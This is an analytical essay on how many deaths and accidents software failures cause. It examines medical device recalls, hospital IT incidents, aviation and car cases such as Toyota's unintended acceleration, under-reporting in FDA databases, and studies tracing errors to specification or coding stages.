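*Recalls and safety alerts involving pacemakers and implantable cardioverter-defibrillator generators* (Maisel, Sweeney and colleagues, 2001) reviewed the FDA's weekly reports from 1990 to 2000 and found 52 recalls and safety alerts covering 523,145 heart implants. Computer errors caused only ten of the 52, but those ten covered 216,533 devices, or 41% of the total. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by a National Research Council committee of experts for the US National Academies, explains that a software flaw in an implant is so worrying because, although one failure affects one patient, every patient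 with the same model carries the same flaw.

Maisel and colleagues also calculated a rate, which few studies of recalls do. Recalls and alerts affected 16.4 implanted defibrillators per 100 patient-years, compared with 6.7 pacemakers. In a typical year, a recall or alert affected about one defibrillator patient in six.

Far fewer devices malfunctioned than were subject to recalls or alerts. Finn's *Malfunction Rates Rising in ICDs, Falling in Pacemakers* reports a later analysis by Maisel and FDA investigators covering 1990 to 2002. In that time doctors implanted 2.25 million pacemakers and removed 8,834 because of confirmed malfunctions of any kind, about 0.4%. They implanted 416,000 defibrillators and removed 8,489 for the same reason, about 2%. Recalls and alerts had covered 408,500 pacemakers by 2000, more than forty times the number removed for malfunctions.

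Deaths were even rarer. According to BioWorld, a trade news service, the 2001 study reported that doctors had confirmed few deaths from malfunctioning devices. Medtronic, which makes the implants, argued at the time that recalls were increasing because detection had improved, not because faults had become more common. The company had an obvious interest in this explanation, but the number of recalls cannot disprove it.

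The FDA also collects reports of *adverse events*, meaning malfunctions, injuries and deaths that manufacturers, hospitals and volunteers associate with a device. The National Research Council cites almost 30,000 deaths and almost 600,000 injuries in this database between 1985 and 2005. Multiplying 30,000 by 7.7%, the share of recalls due to software, would not give a reliable estimate of the deaths software caused (about 2,300), because the evidence above suggests that a software recall does not involve as many deaths as other recalls.

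Alemzadeh and colleagues found 75,267 computer-related adverse events from 2006 to 2011. About half involved a few device types that the researchers considered especially critical to safety. The reports on these devices included 397 deaths and 18,237 injuries. Implanted defibrillators and pacemakers accounted for 353 of the deaths.

The 397 deaths cannot all be attributed to programming errors, because the researchers counted battery and circuit failures as computer-related, reasoning that a well-designed computer should detect such problems and protect the patient. A report that a patient died does not establish that the device was the cause, and people with implanted defibrillators are often very ill. The number of deaths bore little relation to the number of recalls. Systems that process medical images had 15 safety-critical recalls and one reported death, while implanted defibrillators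 had two such recalls and 293 reported deaths.

### Incidents in hospitals

Hospitals also depend on computers outside medical devices, such as those that hold patient records and prescriptions. In their public lecture *Computer Bugs in Hospitals*, Thomas and Thimbleby (2018) quoted two estimates of the share of reported incidents that are computer-related, 0.2% and almost 25%. The estimates came from studies that measured different things, but Thomas and Thimbleby presented the gap as a sign of how uncertain the data are.

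The low figure comes from *An analysis of computer-related patient safety incidents* (Magrabi, Ong and colleagues, 2010). The study found 99 incidents involving a computer among 42,616 reports that health workers in one Australian state had submitted voluntarily between 2003 and 2005. The reports covered patient safety in general, so computer incidents were counted alongside everything else that can go wrong in a hospital.

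The high figure comes from a database that covers only medication errors. The Joint Commission's *Safely implementing health information and converging technologies* (2008) reports that American health care organisations recorded 176,409 such errors in 2006, and that some aspect of computer technology was a cause of 43,372 of them. Typing data into a computer accounts for 24,715 of these, and systems in which doctors order drugs electronically account for another 10,752, which together make up 82%. Many of these would have been handwriting errors in a hospital without computers.

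Only 1.25% of all errors in the database caused harm, and the share was below 1% for both kinds of data entry. In its text, the Joint Commission attributes 5% of the harmful computer-related errors to mislabelled barcodes, but its table lists only 20 such barcode errors. The 5% must therefore be the share of those 20 that caused harm, which is one error. An earlier study of the same reporting programme, described in *Computerized prescribing may reduce some harmful medication errors*, found more than 7,000 errors linked to electronic ordering in seven months of 2003. About 0.1% of them, or roughly seven, led to harm. The researchers concluded that voluntary reports like these cannot show whether one hospital makes more errors than another.

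The share of problems that lay with machines rather than people also differs between databases. In the Australian reports, 55% of the problems lay with the machine and 45% in human-computer interaction. Magrabi, Ong and colleagues (2012), in *Using FDA reports to inform a classification for health information technology*, applied an extended version of their classification to the FDA's adverse event reports. They searched 899,768 reports from January 2008 to July 2010 and found 436 events involving health information technology. Forty-six of these involved harm to patients, including four deaths. In the FDA reports, 96% of the problems lay with the machine and 4% in human-computer interaction.

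The FDA's database exists for reporting faulty products, so someone who picked the wrong patient from a confusing menu may not have thought to report it there. The difference is probably too large to be explained by worse American software or by American nurses being better with computers. In Pennsylvania, where hospitals report to a patient safety agency, Marella and a colleague analysed 3,099 reports about electronic health records and found that most involved data entry mistakes and few involved technical failures. MacKenzie's figure of 92% for human-computer interaction depended on accidents to three airliners. In hospitals, the figure can range from 4% to well over half, depending on who files the report.

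Serious incidents can also end without any injury. The National Research Council describes a hospital near Chicago where a software failure made all medication records inaccessible for almost a day. Staff collected paper records from the nurses' stations and retyped everything, and no patient was harmed. An incident database would record this as a harmless event, although patients avoided harm only because the hospital still had paper records.

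### The estimate of 880 deaths a year

Thomas and Thimbleby also calculated, in three steps, that defects in computer systems contribute to 880 deaths a year in England.

1. A study had estimated that 440,000 preventable adverse events contribute to the death of hospital patients in the United States each year.
2. The United Kingdom has a fifth as many people, which gives 440,000 ÷ 5 = 88,000.
3. If defects and inefficiencies in computer systems play a part in 1% of these, the result is 88,000 × 0.01 = 880.

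(The population in the second step is that of the whole United Kingdom, so the result should be for the United Kingdom too.)

Thomas and Thimbleby acknowledged that their 1% was an assumption. They considered it conservative, but no study had measured the true share. The same calculation gives 176 deaths with the Australian share of 0.2%, and 22,000 with the 25% from medication errors. The starting figure is equally open to question. The official British reporting system recorded about 10,800 events a year that caused serious harm or death, far below the 88,000 deaths in the second step. One per cent of 10,800 is 108, and not all of those would be deaths. Thomas and Thimbleby thought that the official system missed many cases, and they called for urgent research to find the real number. Their figure of 880 illustrates how many people might be dying, and it is not comparable with MacKenzie's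 count, in which every entry is an identifiable event.

The lecture also cites a study by Han and colleagues that, unlike the databases, counted patients as well as deaths. They compared mortality among children at one hospital before and after it introduced a commercial computer system. Mortality rose from 2.8% (39 of 1,394 patients) to 6.6% (36 of 548). At the earlier rate, about 15 patients in the second group would have died, so there were about 21 more deaths than expected.

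A comparison of one hospital before and after a change cannot exclude other explanations, and Thomas and Thimbleby acknowledged that a single badly configured system might prove little about others. Han and colleagues argued that staff lost time with patients because they were using the computer, and that greater efficiency did not make up for it. If the computer did cause harm in this way, a proof about the program would not have revealed it unless the specification limited how long a nurse may spend at a keyboard while a child is in danger.

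### Software in aircraft accidents

Civil aviation has the best reputation of any industry for safe software. The National Research Council's committee wrote in 2007 that many people credited the certification of aircraft software for an excellent safety record, "with software implicated in only a handful of incidents". The committee made this remark in passing, without counting incidents, more than a decade before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

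The same chapter describes several incidents that had happened within the previous three years. Nobody died in any of them.

- In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in one engine, and a second began to fluctuate, after a fault in a computer that managed the fuel. A backup computer was working, but faulty logic in the software left the failing one in charge.
- In August 2005, instruments on a Boeing 777 leaving Perth indicated that it was flying too fast and also that it was about to stall. An accelerometer had failed earlier, and the unit had recorded the failure in its memory. A software flaw meant that the unit did not check this record after somebody turned the power off and on again.
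- In October 2005, an Airbus A319 on its way to Budapest lost cockpit power, including the radio. The pilots could have restored the power with one action, but the screen did not show it because other items were above it in a list.

The worst near miss resulted from a failure on the ground. In September 2004 a control centre in California lost all voice contact with the aircraft it was guiding, because a timer in its software reached zero and shut the system down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, knew about the bug and had ordered staff to restart the system every 30 days, but staff had not done so. The backup failed within a minute of starting. At least five times, aircraft came closer together than the rules allow, and according to the New York Times only the collision-avoidance systems on board prevented collisions.

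Those systems also run on software. Accident records include the harm that computers help to cause but not the accidents they prevent, so even a complete count would not show whether computers had made flying more dangerous.

The committee found that investigators of fatal crashes had generally not blamed software directly for an aviation disaster. This agrees with Derek Jones's search of American accident reports, but the committee used a broader definition of involvement than Jones did. It judged that the 1997 crash of a Korean Air 747 in Guam, which killed more than 200 people, would almost certainly not have happened if a system that warns of aircraft flying too low had been configured correctly. It also mentioned several accidents that investigators attributed to *mode confusion*, in which the software did what its designers intended but not what the pilots expected. The number of deaths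 attributed to aviation software ranges from almost none to several hundred, depending on whether such cases are counted.

Researchers who study these accidents closely have mostly stopped trying to sort them into software failures and others. *Software contributions to aircraft adverse events* (Favarò, Jackson and colleagues, 2013) examines five aircraft accidents and incidents that involved software. It argues that traditional risk analysis does not properly capture how software errors contribute to accidents, and looks instead for recurrent patterns in these contributions and the circumstances that trigger them. *Software in Military Aviation and Drone Mishaps* (Foreman, Favarò and colleagues) applies the same approach to military aircraft. It recommends that every accident report include a section on the role of software, and that software experts take part in investigations.

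The five cases were chosen because they involve software, so they cannot show how often software is involved. But the recommendation suggests that investigators did not routinely ask what the software did, which is another reason to be wary of low counts like Jones's.

The National Research Council notes that accident rates are higher in military than in commercial aviation, and that unstable software is often cited as a cause of the loss of at least one F/A-22 test aircraft. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. An accident rate cannot be estimated from these cases without the number of hours flown.

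### How much accident-free operation can show

If all these doubts disappeared and a computer on an aircraft had run for many hours without failure, the length of that record would set an upper limit on the computer's plausible failure rate.

Let λ be the average number of failures per hour. If this rate is constant and one failure does not make another more likely, the probability of seeing no failure in n hours is

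P(no failure in n hours) = e^(−λn)

A high rate makes a long clean record improbable. Statisticians usually rule out any rate under which the observed result would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The limit is therefore the value of λ for which

e^(−λn) = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about three per 1,000 hours. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the record does not establish that.

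Aviation engineers commonly aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To demonstrate this by operation alone, they would need three billion hours without a failure (3/n = one in a billion). One computer running continuously would take about 342,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years. If a single failure occurred, the requirement would rise from 3 billion to about 4.7 billion hours.

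The same calculation applies to tests instead of hours. Jackson gives an example with a more modest target, one failure in a thousand inputs, and a stricter standard of 99% confidence. This takes about 5,000 tests without a failure. If testing reveals ten bugs, it takes closer to 20,000 further tests without a failure. Jackson argues that programmers should feel less confident after finding and fixing ten bugs, because the ten are evidence that there are more, although many programmers feel more confident.

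Customers have asked for reliability they could not have checked. The FAA once specified that a new air traffic control system should be out of service for no more than three seconds a year. According to Jackson, just collecting the data to show that the system met this requirement would have taken ten years. The agency later relaxed the limit to five minutes, and eventually cancelled the project after spending several billion dollars.

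The formula also gives too favourable a result, because it assumes that neither the software nor the way people use it changes. Strictly, operating time should be counted from zero again after each update. This matters in practice because later changes introduced four fifths of the software defects behind the FDA's recalls from the 1990s.

Engineers can avoid the three billion hours of testing by installing two computers. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. Demonstrating a rate of one in 100,000 hours takes only 300,000 hours, which ten test machines could complete in under four years. But the failures are not independent if both computers run the same program, because both copies will make the same mistake on the same input. In California the backup failed within a minute, and on the A340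 the software never switched to a working backup.

Pooling the records of many aircraft gives a tighter upper bound on the rate of disasters caused by programming errors, but the bound applies to an average over many programs. If the world's airliners had flown 500 million hours over ten years without such a disaster, the upper bound would be six per billion hours, which is not far from the target. Different teams would have written and certified those programs with great care, so the record would be good evidence for the way the industry builds software, but hardly any evidence about a new program built in another way.

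Advocates of formal proof are right that no feasible amount of testing can show that a new program is as reliable as aviation requires. But a proof alone does not establish how likely the program is to fail, because the probability that one of the proof's premises is false has to be estimated by other means.

### Road vehicles

Far more people die on the road than in the air, and the United States records road deaths thoroughly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration keeps data on every fatal accident, and Jackson put the number of these at about 40,000 a year. It also has data on how particular models fare in crashes, and car makers send it warranty claims, defect reports and customer complaints. Researchers can use these records to find out which design features make a car more dangerous. Jackson contrasted these databases with the lack of records for software, writing that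 society had "almost no data on the causes or effects of software failure".

In 2005 Toyota identified a software flaw that could make its Prius hybrid stall or shut down at high speed. The National Research Council gives the number of cars with the flaw as 23,900, but this figure does not measure how many stalled or how many people were hurt. The later dispute over unintended acceleration in Toyota cars shows how hard it can be to establish that a suspected defect caused a death.

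The committee also noted that wear often gives warning of a mechanical failure, whereas a software failure can be sudden and, because a modern car's systems depend on each other, can have effects far from where it started. The lack of a physical trace, which MacKenzie mentioned, is a problem in cars too. If an engine cuts out on a motorway but starts again after the driver has coasted to the side, the driver has little to show a mechanic.

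Cars would otherwise be ideal for the calculation in the previous section. If ten million cars ran the same software and each drove for 300 hours a year, they would accumulate three billion hours in a year, as much as the fleet of 1,000 aircraft would in 1,000 years. That would be enough to demonstrate, within a year of a popular car's release, a level of reliability that is impossible to demonstrate for a new airliner. However, the drivers would be the test subjects, and the demonstration would work only if every dangerous failure were recorded in a database that identified software as the cause.

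## How complete and accurate the records are

A dangerous failure appears in a database as a software failure only if somebody notices and reports it, the report reaches a database that researchers can read, and an investigator identifies the cause correctly. Auditors, journalists and researchers have found failures that were missed at each of these stages. They have also found published reports of software failures that never happened.

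### Device problems in American hospitals in 1984

The best-known measurement of under-reporting comes from *Medical Devices* (1986), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for the US Congress. Of the device problems GAO's auditors learned about from hospitals, 99% had never reached the FDA. Chelimsky (1987), who directed the work, explained the method in testimony to Congress, also titled *Medical Devices*.

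The auditors sent questionnaires to a representative sample of community hospitals with at least 50 beds, and 1,651 of the 2,038 hospitals replied. The questions covered problems in 1984 with ten types of device, including infusion pumps, anaesthesia machines and alarms for irregular heartbeats. If hospital staff had reported a problem to an outside organisation, the auditors asked that organisation what it had done with the report. They traced each report in this way until they reached the FDA or found where it had stopped.

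The auditors estimated from the replies that hospitals knew of 1,175 problems. Staff had reported 593 of these, about half, to someone outside the hospital. They made 83% of the reports orally, often to a sales representative or a regional office. The auditors found only 12% of the incidents in the manufacturers' central files. The FDA had a record of fewer than 1% of the problems.

Hospitals were less likely to report a problem outside the hospital if it had injured a patient, and they did not report the one problem that involved a death. A warranty or service contract nearly doubled the reporting rate, presumably because it covered the repair.

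Staff also reported design flaws more readily than mistakes in using a device. A database that depends on such reports will underrepresent problems in human-computer interaction relative to machine faults. This may partly explain why Magrabi's group classified only 4% of the problems in FDA reports as human-computer interaction.

The survey did not measure how many device failures software caused. Hospital staff mainly attributed failures to wear, defective components, design flaws and improper use, and the published findings do not separate software from the rest. The National Research Council nevertheless cited the survey as evidence for the plausible claim that software causes many more device failures than recall figures suggest.

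### Why multiplying by 100 gives a wrong answer

Even if only 1% of problems reach the regulator, multiplying an official count by 100 may not give a reliable total. For the almost 30,000 deaths in the FDA's database between 1985 and 2005, it would give about three million deaths, or 150,000 a year, which is nearly four times Jackson's figure for fatal road accidents in the United States.

The 1% figure covers only ten types of device, which a panel of experts chose because it expected them to cause trouble, so the figure does not apply to devices in general. It also does not apply to deaths, since 91% of the problems had not injured anyone.

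The figure of 1,175 is an estimate of how many problems the auditors would have heard about if they had asked every hospital for one significant problem, with a margin of error of 115 either way. It leaves out some problems that occurred, because a hospital with five problems contributed only one. The "less than 1%" that reached the FDA means fewer than 12 of the 1,175. Such a small number makes the multiplier very uncertain. It would be 107 if 11 problems had reached the FDA, and 392 if three had.

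Reporting has also changed since 1984. A rule requiring manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions took effect on 13 December of that year, near the end of the period the survey covered. According to GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989), only about a quarter of the manufacturers that the FDA expected to report did so in any year after 1985. Congress extended the duty to hospitals and distributors in 1990, according to GAO's *Improvements Needed in FDA's System for Monitoring Problems With Approved Devices*.

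GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) found that manufacturers sent the FDA almost four times as many reports in fiscal years 1991 to 1994 as in the four years before. If the true number of problems had stayed the same, the multiplier needed to estimate it from the reports would have fallen from, say, 100 in the earlier period to about 25 in the later one. The true number probably changed, since the industry was growing, which makes any fixed multiplier even harder to defend.

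### Reports that the public could not see

A report can also reach the regulator without being made public. In March 2019, KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* revealed that the FDA had let the makers of about 100 devices send reports of injuries and malfunctions to an internal database. Manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents there since 2016. The programme began in 2000 to spare the agency's staff from reading thousands of nearly identical reports one by one. Robert Califf, who led the FDA until 2017, told the reporters he had never heard of it.

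For some devices, the public database left out most reports. In 2016 it received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the internal database received nearly 10,000, so the public database held less than 1% of that year's stapler reports.

In 2013, researchers at Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the maker of the da Vinci, a computer-controlled surgical robot, was filing remarkably few injury reports. Within months, the FDA let the company file a single public report for about 1,400 injuries alleged in lawsuits, some of them from as early as 2004, so a researcher counting reports would have counted them as one injury.

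Homa Alemzadeh, who led the 2013 study of computer-related recalls from 2006 to 2011, did not know about such exemptions while using the public database to study surgical robots. Implantable defibrillators still had an exemption like the one for staplers in 2019. Defibrillators and pacemakers account for most of the deaths in the 2013 study. If their makers already had exemptions between 2006 and 2011, the study's figures for injuries and malfunctions are too low.

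The FDA released the internal database in June 2019. *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*, by KFF Health News, analysed its 5.7 million reports from two decades. The largest group, 2.4 million reports, concerned blood glucose meters, which are small computers. Common problems included incorrect messages and loss of power. Another 2.1 million reports concerned dental implants and nearly half a million concerned breast implants, so almost half of the hidden reports were about devices without a computer.

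The database also contained 176 deaths, although the FDA required companies to report almost all deaths publicly. That is less than 1% of the number in the public database up to 2005. Including the hidden reports therefore raises the number of known stapler malfunctions more than a hundredfold but hardly changes the number of known deaths. The public death count has a different weakness, because the FDA also let makers of certain heart implants summarise hundreds of deaths in one filing, 347 in one case.

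Summary reporting continued after the programme ended. Under the replacement programme, 87% of device types qualify for summary reports of malfunctions. Each summary report appears in the public database as a single entry, with a note of how many events it covers.

### What accident reports leave out

Even a complete set of reports would add little to the debate over formal verification if the reports did not explain what went wrong. Gleirscher and colleagues describe a study of 377 reports from open databases in aviation, road transport, rail, energy and other industries. The root cause analyses were poor. Some did not go deep enough, some would have been too expensive or technically impossible to extend, and others were inaccessible to the researchers. The reports rarely described software faults or specification errors in enough detail to show which technology was involved or what had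 gone wrong in development.

Reports from aerospace, rail, power plants and the process industry contained deeper analyses than those from the car industry, which the researchers attribute to differences in regulation. The car reports also attributed relatively few accidents to technology, including software, but this is weak evidence that software in cars seldom fails. Investigators who stop early will probably blame the driver or the road before they find a fault in a program, so shallow reports would show few software causes even if software often failed.

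The researchers also concluded that open databases tend to be less informative than closed ones, even in industries where the law requires a root cause analysis. Their sample came only from open databases, so the comparison must rest on other evidence, perhaps their interviews with safety experts. If the conclusion is right, the more informative databases are the ones outsiders cannot check. MacKenzie noted that confidential databases might reduce under-reporting, because people may admit more when their names and employers stay secret.

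These findings come from Dai Yang's 2016 master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich. In *Safety Practice and its Practitioners*, Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2018) describe it as an exploratory analysis of more than 370 reports from aviation, road transport and rail, and do not mention energy. Neither summary explains how Yang chose the reports or how many came from each industry. The thesis is good evidence that these weaknesses exist, but it cannot show how common they are in accident reports generally.

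Gleirscher and Nyokabi add that the reports listed human errors and specification errors as root causes more often than implementation errors. The reports may undercount implementation errors, because finding one usually takes someone who can read the code, and the reports seldom went into such detail. This weakens the finding as evidence against formal verification, which removes only implementation errors.

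Yang also interviewed seven safety practitioners, and an eighth interview came from another thesis at the same university. Four of the eight experts had worked on cars and three on aircraft. They said investigators sometimes cannot classify a cause because nobody has clearly described the system's architecture or where one technology ends and another begins.

One expert thought that the hidden number of software-related incidents was probably much larger than the known number. Gleirscher and colleagues shared this intuition but acknowledged that they had no clear evidence for it. The expert may well be right, but we cannot estimate the size of the undercount from one anonymous opinion.

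### Toyota's unintended acceleration

The Toyota dispute shows that people may still disagree about a cause after years of investigation. Drivers complained that their cars had accelerated without their input. A computer in these cars opened the throttle, which controls the engine's power, in response to signals from the accelerator pedal, so a fault in the computer or its program could in principle open the throttle by itself.

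The first explanation was that floor mats had trapped pedals and some pedals had stuck. Mechanical causes for some of the accelerations do not rule out an electronic cause for others.

At the US government's request, NASA engineers tested the hardware and software of Toyota's electronic throttle control system. Government researchers also exposed cars to electromagnetic radiation to see whether it would disturb them. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* reproduces passages of the January 2011 report, in which the engineers identified failures that could make an engine idle too fast, hesitate or surge. Some of these failures might not store a diagnostic code, so a mechanic would find nothing afterwards. But the driver could stop the effect by releasing the accelerator or overcome it by braking.

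The engineers found no proof that the electronics had caused the large throttle openings drivers described. They wrote that this "does not mean it could not occur", but that their work had not shown the electronics to be a likely cause. Later summaries left out parts of this conclusion. Gleirscher and colleagues call the analysis inconclusive, which omits the judgment about likelihood. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced that NASA had found no evidence of an electronic cause, and the sentence it quoted from NASA's principal engineer did not include the warning that one could still exist.

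Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy, objected to the evidence behind that judgment. It argued that the investigators had relied on complaints and warranty repairs to decide whether electronic failures were common enough to explain the accelerations. This reasoning works only if owners and dealers report such failures reliably, and a fault that stores no code gives a dealer nothing to repair. In another response that year, the consultancy complained that the road safety regulator had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to find out how the investigators had reached their conclusions.

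The software was examined more closely in a lawsuit over an Oklahoma crash in which Jean Bookout was driving a 2005 Camry. Two experts for the plaintiffs, Michael Barr and Philip Koopman, criticised both the code and how Toyota had developed it. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), they testified that nobody had peer-reviewed the code and that Toyota had not checked the program in a second processor, which a supplier had provided.

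Koopman also criticised the program for having more than 10,000 global variables, which are stored values that any part of a program can read or change. With so many, it is very hard to tell which part changed a value, or when. He considered five or ten acceptable in practice.

The processor ran several tasks, each a separate piece of the program. Barr also concluded that the death of one task had more likely than not caused the acceleration that led to the crash. The jury found against Toyota in October 2013.

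According to a summary in *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota* (2013), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, the evidence showed plausible ways for the software to cause unintended acceleration, but nothing directly linked them to Bookout's crash. A 2016 article in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* was harsher, arguing that convincing but technically unsound arguments had apparently led the jury to a wrong conclusion about the software.

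Both sides had some conflict of interest. The article disclosed that several car makers had hired its author's company since he reviewed the trial, and Koopman (2014) disclosed in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* that he had testified for the plaintiffs.

The investigators were answering different questions, although Gleirscher and colleagues present the three analyses as successive attempts to explain one incident. NASA considered complaints about many cars, while Barr considered one crash. If software had caused ten out of a thousand reported accelerations, NASA would have been right that it was not a likely cause of the reports, and Barr could still have been right that it caused the crash he considered. In a civil trial, he also had to show only that this was more likely than not.

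The evidence that Toyota's software had serious weaknesses is stronger than the evidence that those weaknesses killed anyone, and only the latter matters for a count of deaths. The Los Angeles Times linked 102 deaths to sudden acceleration and related problems. Software could have caused almost all of them or none, and inspecting the code alone cannot settle which.

Gleirscher and colleagues suggest using formal methods in accident investigation, together with standardised recorders like the black boxes in aircraft. Analysis of a program can establish whether a failure is possible, and a recording can then show whether it happened. Without such a recording, even a perfect analysis of Toyota's code would not have established what caused the Bookout crash.

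### Accidents that retelling creates

Newspapers can also report software accidents that nobody has identified. In 1999 the Sunday Times interviewed Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University who analyses air accidents. On 27 June it reported that a study he had done of air disasters showed that software flaws and computer errors had contributed to at least 30 accidents and dangerous incidents in ten years. Ladkin (1999) replied that he had done no such study and that the reported results were false.

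By the next day, newspapers were making a stronger claim. The Hamburger Abendblatt wrote that software errors had *caused* at least 30 accidents, and Bild, Germany's largest newspaper, wrote that the computer had been to blame 30 times. Newspapers in Austria and Australia also ran the story.

The number may have come from Ladkin's analysis of a single accident, the 1994 crash of a China Airlines Airbus at Nagoya, Japan, which killed 264 people. He had identified 30 fundamental causes in the official report, only about three of which concerned the design of the automated cockpit. He knew of no airline accident in the previous ten years caused by a "computer error", but knew of several in which the interaction between pilots and automation had played a part.

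The Sunday Times published a correction two weeks later, saying that the accidents were partly attributable to computer design but that Ladkin's studies did not show a malfunction. The correction still implied that there had been 30 accidents. Ladkin spent about 50 hours trying to correct the record. Even his own account mistranslates the Bild article, giving 30 crashes in 30 years where the German text he reproduces has 30 in ten.

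Specialists also misreport accident figures. The National Research Council's report attributes more than five deaths to the Therac-25 and cites Leveson and Turner, but their article describes six overdoses, not all of which were fatal. Gleirscher and colleagues say that MacKenzie attributed 92% of incidents to human-computer interaction, but his figure is a share of deaths. These errors exaggerate how deadly software has been and how often human-computer interaction causes accidents.

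An accurate short retelling can also mislead. For example, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 gave contradictory speed warnings near Perth in 2005 because of a failed accelerometer and a software flaw. According to the National Research Council, the pilot disconnected the autopilot and tried to descend, but the automatic throttle made the aircraft climb 2,000 feet. He eventually returned to Perth and landed safely.

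The trouble began with a broken accelerometer, but it also involved a programming problem that formal verification might have caught, so a list that gives only one of these causes is incomplete. If the list places the incident among fatal accidents without explanation, readers may wrongly assume that people died.

### Failures that engineers do not write down

Some information never reaches regulators or journalists because engineers don't record it. *Learning From Software Failures* (Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten engineers in the flight software department of a national space research centre. The department supports around 15 space missions, and the researchers expected to find good practice there.

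None of the ten engineers described a formal process for learning from failures. Eight said that individuals recorded lessons informally, if they chose to, and half said that nobody documented them. The engineers kept lists of problems, but one explained that they studied problems to fix them rather than to learn from them. Their written records were scattered across an issue tracker, meeting notes and wiki pages that few people read. Severe failures were more likely to get their own record, so even the internal files don't accurately show how often things go wrong.

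In practice, engineers with a problem usually went to one very experienced colleague. He recalled a project manager calling him in tears because a satellite would not start. He recognised the failure, which somebody had fixed three months earlier. All ten engineers had seen the same kinds of failure recur, and six mentioned that knowledge disappeared when people left. They mainly blamed a lack of time, although several admitted that repeating mistakes also took time.

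The study is small, and two of the ten engineers co-wrote it, though they did not help collect or analyse the data. Five interviews at other organisations, in defence, health care, manufacturing and the car industry, produced similar findings. The researchers did not count failures or examine accidents, so the study cannot show how many software-related accidents are missing from public databases. It does suggest that a better reporting law would recover only part of the missing information, because companies cannot report causes that nobody recorded.

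Poor records also make formal verification harder to apply, because engineers need an exact description of what went wrong before they can prove that a new program is free of the same failure.

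## Studies of where in development the errors arose

A few organisations have kept records detailed enough for researchers to trace errors to the stage of development where they arose. The stage matters because proving a program correct removes implementation errors but not specification errors.

### Errors found before release

Albert Endres carried out one of the earliest of these studies at IBM. *An Analysis of Errors and Their Causes in System Programs* (1975) covers 432 errors found during internal testing of the company's DOS/VS operating system. Endres sorted them by kind of mistake. Nearly half came from misunderstanding the problem or choosing the wrong way to solve it, 38% from programming the solution, and the rest were clerical slips. Because the errors were found in laboratory tests of an operating system, the study cannot show which kind of mistake is most likely to hurt someone.

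*A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (1991) uses fault tree analysis to trace about 700 errors in four commercial programs for measurement and control. This method starts from a failure and works back through the conditions that could have produced it. Of the four mechanisms that stood out, two were misunderstandings of how hardware and software should work together, and two were misunderstandings of what the system or one of its modules was supposed to do.

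The most cited study in this debate, Robyn Lutz's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993), covers two NASA space probes, Voyager and Galileo. It examined errors that engineers found late in development, while integrating the parts and testing the whole system. Lutz classified 87 Voyager errors and 122 Galileo errors as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic.

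For each error, Lutz identified the fault in the program, then the human mistake behind it, such as misreading an interface specification. Lutz then looked for a weakness in the way people worked that led to the mistake, such as poor communication between the systems engineers and the programmers.

At the first step, the most common error was a function that was present but behaved incorrectly, which accounted for 52% of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47% on Galileo. The other errors were missing operations, wrong values in conditions or limits, and faulty interaction with other components. Errors in conditions or limits were especially likely to be safety-related, at 73%.

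At the second step, most of these faults traced back to the requirements. The interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, and the main cause of the others was failure to recognise or understand a requirement.

This result only partly supports the common claim that proof would not have helped. If a programmer misreads a correct specification, the program departs from the specification, and an attempt to prove the program correct will fail. Proof can therefore catch some errors that began as misunderstandings, but not those where nobody wrote the requirement down. Lutz found that missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors that involved recognising requirements.

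The sample also probably makes coding mistakes look rarer than they were. Programmers usually test their own modules first, which removes many simple slips before anyone assembles the system, but a misunderstanding between two teams may not show until their parts are combined. The engineers found all 209 errors before deployment, so none had caused an accident.

### Errors in operation

Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations*, studied all 199 critical anomalies that seven spacecraft had experienced between launch and August 2001. An anomaly was anything that surprised an operator, so the reports include near misses and cases in which the operator, not the software, was wrong. Two analysts classified every report separately and then settled their differences. They recorded what the spacecraft team was doing at the time, what triggered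 the anomaly, what the team changed afterwards and how.

The most common remedy was a change to procedures or documentation, in 61 cases (31%). Engineers changed software on the ground in 45 cases and software on the spacecraft in 44. Roughly a third of the changes to spacecraft software added a new requirement, a third corrected the design, and a third corrected the code. About 15 anomalies, or 7% of the total, were therefore coding errors in spacecraft software. Even if every change to ground software also corrected a coding error, the total would be only 60, or 30%.

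These figures describe repairs, which do not always show where the error began. Nobody can replace a broken part on a distant spacecraft, so engineers often change the software to work around it. Lutz and Mikulski (2003), in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, found that the new requirements rarely fixed errors in old ones. Most dealt with rare events or failing hardware. So not every new requirement reflects a specification error that someone should have found before launch.

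Three of the seven spacecraft accounted for 149 of the 199 anomalies, and one laboratory ran all seven missions. Two studies of other software, both cited by Lutz and Mikulski, disagree with each other. Lauesen and Vinter found that missing requirements were the most frequent cause of defects reported in the months after a product's release. Leszak and colleagues studied defects from before operation and found that implementation defects took up 75% of the effort. That figure measures effort, not the number of errors, but it is still a reason not to assume that the spacecraft results apply to all software.

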